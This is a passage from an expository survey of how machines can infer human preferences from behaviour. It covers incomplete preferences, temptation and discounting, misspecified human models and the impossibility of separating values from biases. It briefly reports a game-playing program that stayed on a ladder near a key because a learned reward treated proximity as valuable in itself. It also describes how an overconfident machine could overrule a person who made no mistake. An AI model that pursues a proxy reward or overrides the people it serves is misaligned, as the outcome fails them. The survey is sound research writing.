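People's preferences may depart from the standard model by being intransitive as well as incomplete. *Ever since Ellsberg* reports both in the same data on choices under uncertainty. Incomplete preferences are usually represented by a set of utility functions, but this assumes transitivity, so it can't describe someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### How forced choice turns imprecision into noise

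Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why a forced choice can hide incomplete preferences. They imagine a rational person with two utility functions that sometimes disagree. If this person has to choose anyway, they combine the two with a weight that varies randomly from one decision to the next around an average of t. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be how much better x is than y under each function. Then, approximately,

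P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and τ measures how much the weight varies. The formula has the same form as a standard model of someone with one utility function who makes random errors. In that model, the numerator is the gap in utility and the denominator is the scale of the noise.

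For the commuter, the two functions are speed and quiet. Suppose t = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, so that the weight on speed falls between 0.4 and 0.6 on about 95% of mornings. The improved motorway beats the lane by 6 on speed and loses by 5 on quiet, so the average gap is 0.5 and the noise is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. The commuter then takes the improved motorway on about 82% of mornings. These are the predictions for three kinds of commuter:

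| Choice | One weight of 0.5, noise with σ = 1 | Arbitrary pick between unranked roads | New weight each morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway over lane | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Improved motorway over lane | 62% | 50% | 82% |
| Improved motorway over original | 62% | 100% | almost 100% |

All three models predict the same choices until the motorway improves. After that, the ordinary noisy model oddly predicts that 38% of the time people would take a road that is slower and no quieter. Observing a few choices between roads like these could rule out that model.

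Ruling out every model with a single utility function is much harder. The noise in the formula is larger when the two functions disagree, as they do about the motorway and the lane. A commuter with an exact weight of 0.5 might also make more mistakes when roads differ in several ways, because such comparisons are harder. If those mistakes followed the formula, the commuter's choices would match the last column exactly. Even if we knew every choice probability, we couldn't tell whether the commuter's values were imprecise or their judgment was unreliable.

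The difference matters to a machine deciding whether to consult someone. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon analyse a game in which a machine can carry out a plan, do nothing or let the person decide. They prove that letting the person decide is never the machine's best option if it is certain of the person's utility function and believes that the person makes random errors, since the person might reject a better option by mistake. Forced choices can therefore lead an overconfident machine to overrule someone who has made no mistakes. If the person is rational and can report that options are incomparable, letting them decide is never clearly worse than the alternatives.

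### Would a "cannot compare" answer solve the problem?

One remedy is to let people say when they can't compare two options, but Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale. To answer correctly, people would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, which Wang thinks requires careful conceptual work. A developer could rely on a small group of trained experts instead, but they wouldn't represent everyone else.

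When Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants to compare two identical gambles, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payments and to answer "don't know" when the payments were very different. Ordinary people can evidently tell "these are equal" from "I can't rank these", at least for simple gambles.

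Uncertainty is a bigger problem. In a further test, Nielsen and Rigotti asked 200 new participants to compare gambles with hidden payments. When one gamble paid $14 or an unknown amount x and the other paid $14 or a different unknown amount y, 36% said they didn't know how to rank them. About half gave the same answer when the payments were long formulas containing x and y. The researchers took this as a sign that people use the answer sensibly, and it is. But these participants lacked information or couldn't follow the arithmetic, and nothing suggests that their values were incomplete. As Wang feared, people can give the same answer whether they are uncertain or have incomplete values.

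The participants' explanations also didn't show whether they lacked a preference or had one that they couldn't identify. Of those who had used the answer in the main experiment, 75% said that they "did not know which gamble (they) preferred", which could mean either. Karni and Vierø have proposed payment schemes that reward people for honestly reporting how incomplete their preferences are. Such payments can discourage careless answers, but they can't help people report a distinction they don't recognise in themselves.

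Follow-up questions might help distinguish ignorance from incommensurability. If someone can rank two options after learning more about them, they probably struggled because they lacked information. If they still can't, even when one option is slightly improved, incommensurability becomes more likely. But on the epistemic view, the person might still have an exact weight that they can't discover. Giving them more time to think is also an imperfect test because, as Wang argues, deliberation can create a new preference.

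A "cannot compare" answer is useful even when its cause is unclear, because it stops a developer from recording an arbitrary pick as a firm preference. The cause matters more when someone has to decide what to do next. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of a person who can't choose between two insurance policies. Better information about their risk of illness would help if they were unsure of the odds, but not if they were unsure how much risk they would accept.

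## What does the standard method infer from biased or inconsistent people?

A hypothetical commuter makes the same drive on workdays and at weekends. On workdays, when arriving late has consequences, their weight on speed is w = 0.9 and the motorway is worth 10w − 5 = 4 points more than the lane. At weekends, w is 0.3 and the motorway is worth 2 points less than the lane. If they are noisily rational with σ = 1, they take the motorway on about 98% of workday trips and 12% of weekend trips.

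An observer who records equal numbers of both but ignores the day will see the motorway on 55% of trips. The logarithm of the odds is then about 0.2, which gives w ≈ 0.52. This estimate describes someone who is nearly indifferent between the roads, which the commuter never is. More data would only make the observer more confident in the estimate.

Over five workdays and two weekend days, the commuter would take the motorway on about 74% of trips, and the method would estimate a weight of 0.60. A commuter with a stable weight of 0.6 would leave almost the same record.

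The estimate also leads to bad decisions. Suppose a third road scores 5.4 for both speed and quiet. At w = 0.52 it beats the motorway (5.12) and the lane (4.92), so a machine using the pooled estimate would take it every day. The commuter would then lose 2 points on each workday and 0.4 on each weekend day.

A simple remedy for this failure is to make the day part of the state. A single reward function can then weight speed differently on different days, and fitting it to the same trips recovers the weights 0.9 and 0.3. But the observer has to know which circumstances matter. A record of dates wouldn't help if the weight depended on whether a child was asleep in the back.

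### Why bias differs from noise

Noisily rational people choose the best option most often, so the standard method can identify it given enough data. But a systematic bias pushes a person the same way each time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats all mistakes as noise would infer that this person values smoking.

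One well-studied bias is hyperbolic discounting. Standard models multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, but people often behave as if they multiplied it by something like 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. With k = 1 and time in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count as $3.44 and $3.23. The person plans to wait for the extra $10, then takes the $100 when the day comes. With γᵗ the preference never reverses, because the discounted values of both rewards grow by the same factor as they get closer.

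Evans and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into IRL. In their main example, a diner takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An identical doughnut shop was closer to the start, so a preference for either doughnuts or the café doesn't explain the route. A "naive" hyperbolic discounter might take it because they don't foresee giving in when the shop is close. A "sophisticated" one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

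The program uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer how much the diner likes each restaurant, what they believe, how noisy their choices are, and whether and how they discount future rewards. For the first diner, it infers that either the noise is very high or the diner is naive. If the diner is naive, they must value the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. False beliefs are another possible explanation for a diner's choices. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, a diner who ends up at the café may have set out for noodles, believing the shop was open.

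In another test, the diner went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, while a model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people asked the same question, 54% chose the café. This agreement is weak evidence, since both figures are close to 50% and the reported margin of error for the human judges was 7 points.

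Two other experiments support the approach better. In one, 120 people who had already seen the diner favour the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. In the other, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations, and the program's three most likely explanations for each route were the same as theirs. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. These experiments test whether the program agrees with human observers, who may share its mistakes. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find another standard.

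### What the right model of temptation leaves open

Evans and colleagues showed that including temptation in the model can change the inferred preference, but they did not show how much such a model can reveal about preferences in general. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even the correct model, with unlimited data, leaves serious ambiguity about what a person prefers.

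They use the example of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With a discount of 1/(1 + t), the full plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person therefore buys the membership but doesn't use it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

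A very different set of rewards would make a noisy version of the naive person behave in exactly the same way:

| Explanation | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit but gives in | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes joining, dislikes exercise | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, buying looks 1 point better than going home to both people. Afterwards, exercising looks 1 point worse than going home, so their choice probabilities are the same. But with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, the first person's best plan is to exercise, and the second's is to buy and then go home. An assistant that knew exactly how a person discounts still couldn't tell from their choices whether to encourage them to exercise.

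Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment with a limited number of steps, unless the person's discount between now and the next step equals the discount the assistant uses for planning. As with ideal experts, watching the person in a second environment may help. If the gym also sold a membership that made exercise compulsory, the second person would prefer the ordinary membership, while the first, who fully expects to exercise, would have no preference.

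### Good predictions from the wrong values

In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans argue that checking a model's predictions can fail to reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99%, making it less accurate than the wrong model. The wrong model's mistake would matter when a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the boring task.

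Another experiment applied IRL to a simulated procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days of waiting, a standard model with an unknown amount of noise in the person's choices assigned a very high probability to finishing not being worth the effort to them. When the person did the task, the estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

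Other errors come from what the observer assumes about a person's knowledge or options. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew may infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their password may seem to like resetting it. If the observer wrongly thinks an action was available, the person may seem to have had a strong reason to avoid it.

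The hardest case in the post is a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. A model in which he values smoking would predict his behaviour well across many imagined situations, so testing it in more of them wouldn't expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans think that people recognise addiction from their own experience of it, and that this is hard to express as formal assumptions.

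### How accurate must the model of the person be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so we need to know how much small errors matter. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this by simulation, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They represented eight kinds of irrationality as changes to Bellman's equation. For example, a short-sighted person looks only a few steps ahead, and a person with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are.

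Treating these simulated people as noisily rational often gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. Under the noisily rational model, that choice implied that the distant reward wasn't much larger. However, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness, was still much better in many cases than assuming noise.

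Chan and colleagues also found that irrational people can reveal more than rational ones if the observer models them correctly. In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight biases gave better inferences than perfect rationality at some strengths and with enough data. A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever function they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, which gave the observer about as much information as ruling out two of the four functions. This advantage depends on the observer knowing the bias precisely, which is realistic in a simulation but not with people.

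*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, this can happen even if the person's behaviour is as close as we like to the model in every state. But the proof relies on an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded.

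Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose it again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between true and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error.

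The limit can still be loose. A commuter with w = 0.7 and σ = 2 chooses the motorway 73% of the time. An observer who assumes σ = 1 therefore infers w = 0.6, an error of 0.1. Here c is about 0.66 and the divergence is about 0.083, so the formula gives a limit of about 0.5, which rules out little because w lies between 0 and 1.

The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game, and the players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. They could measure this error because they had set the unknown reward themselves, as a single number giving the position of the landing pad. Inferences about people's own values can't be checked against a known answer in this way. The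 theory also assumes that the data are enough to identify the reward.

### Which errors do the standard models tolerate?

In their paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate dropped the assumption that the reward has a convenient form and worked out exactly which errors the usual models tolerate. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, the noisily rational model works with any pattern of mistakes, provided that the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The tempted diner, who chose doughnuts more often than the café they may have preferred, fails this condition.

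Getting the whole ranking of policies right is much harder. A model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors, and the noisily rational and maximum causal entropy models tolerate only errors in the scale of the noise. Even that tolerance assumes that the observer lets rewards take any scale. In the commuter example, the two weights must add up to 1, so a wrong σ changes w itself and can change the ranking of three roads.

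With any of these models, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a wrong inference. In the country lane example, suppose the commuter doesn't care about the village and has γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits gives 4,450 points for driving into the village and −5,000 for driving out one step later. At 0.89 the two cancel. At the commuter's real discount factor the loss counts as 4,500, so a machine that used this reward function on the commuter's behalf would rate the lane 50 points too low.

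An arbitrarily small mistake of this kind can cause an error that Skalse and Abate consider very large, about 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale they use for differences between rankings. Hong and colleagues had found that a wrong discount factor has a limited effect. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assumed a reward with a few identifiable parameters, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including one with thousands of points for a village. As with the traffic jam worth 9,005 points, behaviour alone can't rule such rewards out.

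Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can nearly reverse the inferred ranking. This is less worrying than it sounds. If a commuter takes the motorway 49.9% of the time instead of 50.1%, the inferred preference switches from the motorway to the lane, but the commuter has little to lose from taking the wrong road in either case. The proof uses rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate suggest excluding.

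One alternative is to learn the bias from data instead of assuming it. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from several similar tasks, and concluded that learning the bias is difficult without prior knowledge of it.

### People who are still learning

Some inconsistency disappears with experience. Suppose a commuter with w = 0.6 is new to the city, picks a road at random for 20 mornings, and then settles into taking the motorway 73% of the time. Pooling all the trips gives an estimate for w of about 0.58 after 100 mornings and 0.598 after 1,000. The error from the early trips shrinks as more trips are added, but the error for the workday and weekend commuter does not.

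Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026) prove general results of this kind for two sorts of learner. The first is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero. If the learner faces the same decision repeatedly, the observer can assume that the learner's latest choice is the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's. But the observer is not guaranteed to learn anything beyond the best action. For example, someone who always takes the motorway is a no-regret learner whether they like only the motorway or like every road equally.

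The second learner is noisily rational and chooses using reward estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can recover how much better one option is than another by treating the learner's overall choice frequencies as if they came from someone who had finished learning. If the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the observer's shrinks almost as fast. This also holds with several states, but the guarantee is weaker for options the learner rarely chooses.

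Both results assume that the person has a fixed reward function and gradually discovers how to act on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries many genres of film before finding that they like thrillers most. But the person may have acquired that taste by watching thrillers, in which case the early choices weren't mistakes. The second result also requires the person's estimates to become perfectly accurate, which the researchers acknowledge ignores the limits of human reasoning.

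### Mistaking a means for an end

An observer can also go wrong when the person is neither biased nor confused. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may be looking after their health. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out that an assistant should cook more vegetables if the person likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if the person is looking after their health.

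The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour only by the rewards within it, but they may also consider where the clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps, the learned "reward" of each state equals its long-term value plus a constant. With longer clips, it becomes a mixture of reward and value.

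They show how damaging this can be in an environment with three states. A machine starts in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has a small probability of moving it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. One more move takes it to the goal, which has a large reward and returns the machine to the start. If the goal is worth 100 and attempts to leave succeed 1% of the time, always trying to move on earns an average reward of 0.97 per step.

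Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 points because it leads to the goal. Under this reward, staying there earns 5 points per step, while continuing to the goal earns about 1 per step because the machine then has to wait a long time for another chance. The machine therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Their theorem covers only this small environment, but a similar failure has occurred in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a program trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. It had learned to treat being close to the key as valuable in itself.

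The learned reward lacks the correction in potential shaping, which takes back any bonus for reaching a state when the machine leaves it.

### What a richer model can absorb

A richer model can often account for ignorance and inexperience. A diner who learns that the noodle shop is closed will go elsewhere, but their values haven't changed. Nor have the values of someone who takes a different route after learning the roads. In these cases the observer can describe what the person would do with better information, and the person would probably accept the correction.

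Values that depend on the situation are harder, even when the observer knows which situations matter. If the state includes the type of day, the commuter's reward function gives a clear answer for every trip, but some decisions affect both workdays and weekends. Suppose the council can raise either the motorway's speed score or the lane's quiet score by 1. Improving the motorway adds 0.9 points on a workday when the commuter takes it, and improving the lane adds 0.7 on a weekend day when they take that. With equal numbers of these trips, the council should improve the motorway if a point means the same on both days, but the lane if a weekend point matters 1.5 times as much.

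The trips don't settle how the commuter trades a calm weekend against a quick workday, because they show only how large each preference is compared with the noise in choices on that kind of day. Choices that affect the whole week, such as which car to buy, could help. But the commuter may have no exact rate for this trade, and in that case a better model of their mistakes wouldn't produce one.

Temptation raises a different problem because it can make someone's preferences reverse over time. Skalse and Abate note in their work on discounting that there is then no longer one clear sense in which one policy is better for that person than another. Evans and colleagues try to infer the person's undiscounted preferences, which treats all impatience as a bias. By this measure, exercising after joining is worth 14 points to the first gym member (−16 + 30), although it seemed worth −1 to them at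 the time. This may be the right way to help someone who regrets skipping the gym, but another person might stand by some of their impatience. Choosing between these views means deciding what counts as an error, and we may not be able to decide that from behaviour alone.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss a proposal to rely on choices that people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period. If such reflection led the commuter to a single weight for both workdays and weekends, the observer would have good reason to treat the other weights as mistakes. If the commuter still endorsed 0.9 in one mood and 0.3 in another for the same trip, it would be unclear which single reward function the observer should look for.

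## Can behaviour alone settle what an irrational person values?

To learn what an irrational person values, an observer has to decide which of the person's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle this, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

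### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two parts. The reward function R says what the person values, and the planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

A planner specifies what the person would do under every reward function, including ones they don't have. Perfect optimisation is one planner, and the naive gym member's way of choosing is another. The observer knows the person's policy π and looks for a planner-reward pair that produces it.

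Given any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π, so every reward function is compatible with the policy under some planner, and behaviour by itself doesn't rule any of them out.

Consider a commuter who always takes the motorway and never the lane. These are three of the pairs that fit:

| Description | Reward function | Planner | Better road for them |
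|---|---|---|---|
| Competent lover of speed | w = 0.7 | Picks the best road | Motorway |
| Perfectly incompetent lover of quiet | w = 0.3 | Picks the worst road | Lane |
| Creature of habit who values nothing | Zero for every road | Takes the motorway whatever the rewards | Neither |

If the person is an ideal expert, watching them in a second environment can narrow the possibilities. If they may be irrational, it can rule out particular pairs of a reward function and a way of choosing, but never a reward function itself. Suppose the improved motorway opens and the commuter switches to it. The lover of quiet in the table would have stayed on the old motorway, which is worse for them (3.8 points against 4.1), so the switch rules out that pair. But a commuter who dislikes both speed and quiet, with weights of −0.7 and −0.3, and always picks the worst road would make the same choices as the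 competent lover of speed on any set of roads.

The possible harm is large. The regret of a policy is how much value it loses, under a given reward function, compared with the best policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, if any reward function within fixed limits might be the true one, every policy π a machine could follow satisfies

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

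To see why, we can compare the reward function R that allows the greatest regret with its negative, −R. A policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the difference in value under R between the best and worst policies. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half that difference or more. Suppose one road is worth 1 point and the other −1, but we don't know which is which. Always taking the same road risks losing 2 points per trip compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

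### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is enough to escape most impossibility results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that it fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and they point to three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

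- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The person follows π whatever the rewards are, and values nothing. This is the creature of habit.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did.** The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other action. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **The negation of both.** The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

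All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the policy itself. Any program for a pair that fits the policy can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few instructions to a program for the policy, such as "return 1 if this is the action the policy takes, otherwise 0", produces any of the degenerate pairs. The complexity of each is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest pair that fits.

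Negating both the planner and the reward in the correct pair, whatever that is, also gives a pair that produces the same behaviour. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. This negated pair has exactly the opposite values but is about as simple as the correct one.

These results show that wrong pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. Occam's razor favours them only if the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three arguments.

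One argument is that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function must specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The planner must specify how strongly this "anchoring" affects each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which gambles were rational after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about who is judging, which the policy doesn't supply. Finally, people have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values for a very long time without finding one.

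### Testing the argument

The conjecture is the weakest part. A pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If people's behaviour comes from pursuing certain aims by certain imperfect methods, the shortest program for π might contain those aims and methods, and each degenerate pair would have to include that program and add something. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make a degenerate pair about 1,000 times less likely than the reasonable one.

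But nobody has shown that the shortest program for a person's behaviour divides neatly into aims and methods. It could have many interacting parts, and someone would still have to decide which parts express the person's values and which are failings.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is written as the single symbol "0" and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their theorems to languages that can express operations like negation briefly, as ordinary programming languages can. This seems fair, because anyone designing a language to favour the reasonable pair would already need to know which pair that was.

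Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't make Occam's razor sufficient to identify a person's values either. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward function, so it runs as fast as the policy.

A more promising approach is to examine how the person makes decisions internally. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has those cards. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both aims, even though they are opposites in this hand.

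Alice's thought process would distinguish the two explanations. In one, she wants to win, so she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she wants to lose, so she estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. If we could read her algorithm, with variables named "cards" and "Bob's behaviour", we would know what she wanted. But brains have no labelled variables, so an observer would have to work out what each pattern of activity means, which raises a similar problem.

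Asking Alice what she values doesn't settle the question either, because the policy already includes everything she would say, and a planner can treat speech as one more action. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, which tells us little if we take it literally. To learn from Alice's answer, we have to assume that she is trying to tell the truth about herself and is reasonably good at it.

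Human evolutionary history might also tell us something about the planner, since many apparent biases could be efficient shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach would be extremely hard to carry out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes our goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

### Normative assumptions

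Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's values or rationality that can't be learned from observation. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

People seem to make such assumptions constantly. We take a grandmaster's blunder in a tournament for a mistake, but if the same player blunders against a small child, we suspect them of trying to lose. The impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet our judgements of each other often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we didn't learn from observation alone.

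One shared assumption may be that a person's values fit together. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He knows nothing about the cousin, but a scorpion threatens health, and nearly everyone values health. He proposes calculating an outcome's value to a person as its value for its own sake plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things they value. Suppose someone values catching flu at −100 and believes that vaccination cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated then has an instrumental value of −10 − (−30) = 20.

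This could help with values that never show in behaviour. If the commuter cares about children and believes that traffic endangers them, an observer who knows this can expect the commuter to want less traffic near schools. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard IRL misses such inferences because a reward function records how much someone values being vaccinated but not why. However, the method assumes that people's values follow rationally from their aims and beliefs, and that assumption is itself normative. It also leaves open what to do when the beliefs are false, such as whether a machine should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it harmless.

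Researchers don't yet know how many normative assumptions a machine needs. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational" are enough. Once the machine has a rough model of what a preference is, it can treat psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction as evidence about preferences instead of as more behaviour to predict.

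In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled to separate using a few labelled examples. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste, and that moral concern with purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A program would then make large errors whenever it went beyond the labelled examples, however intelligent it was.

Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to approve of more patient choices than the ones they make, so differences between approval and behaviour might expose some biases. The observer could then need fewer assumptions, but would still have to assume that approval is the better guide to what people value.

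### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn the planner with only weak assumptions. They simulated 12 demonstrators, half with added noise, moving around small mazes. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network served as the planner. The program could adjust the network to fit the demonstrators' behaviour, then search for the rewards under which the network would behave the same way.

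They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward function in every maze behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. So they added a second assumption, either that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To apply the assumption that the person is close to optimal, they trained the network to imitate a rational planner before adjusting it to the data.

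Both versions worked fairly well. On average across the 12 demonstrators, a machine acting on the inferred rewards achieved about 90% of the possible reward with the known-rewards method and 86% with the near-optimal method. The same network achieved 80% when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67% when trained to assume perfect rationality.

The most revealing results came from removing the near-optimal start. These are the figures for the perfectly rational demonstrator. The last column shows how often the program predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed:

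| Treatment of the planner | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be rational | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Network with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning formula | 98% | 26% |

Without the assumption, the program predicted behaviour best and learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator valued. This is the impossibility result in practice.

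The exact formula's 98% also shows how much the neural network reduced performance. Shah and colleagues concluded that errors from the network's approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the demonstrators' biases, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about people. Better networks could reduce those errors. But the demonstrators were simulated, and the assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks is less likely to hold for real people, who may have different habits in each part of their lives.

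Another approach is to make people's choices fit the planner the observer already assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could influence how people express preferences to match a chosen model more closely. An observer who relies on this must assume that the influence changes only how people answer, not what they want.

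### Do language models supply the missing assumptions?

People record their judgements of one another in novels, advice columns and psychology papers. A language model trained on such text may have learned the normative assumptions behind those judgements, as Armstrong's optimistic scenario would require.

Some researchers already use a language model as the planner, so nobody has to write down a list of human biases. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests what a person might prefer and estimates how likely each action would be under each suggestion. The program then applies Bayes' rule to find the most probable preference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to predict its human partner's actions under each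 possible goal, and from these predictions infers what the partner is trying to build.

The inferences are then only as accurate as the language model's assumptions about people. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions and found that the models expected people to be more rational than they were. People make the same mistake about each other, and the models' inferences from other people's choices correlated highly with those that people drew. This is good evidence that language models share some human assumptions, but shared assumptions can still be inaccurate.

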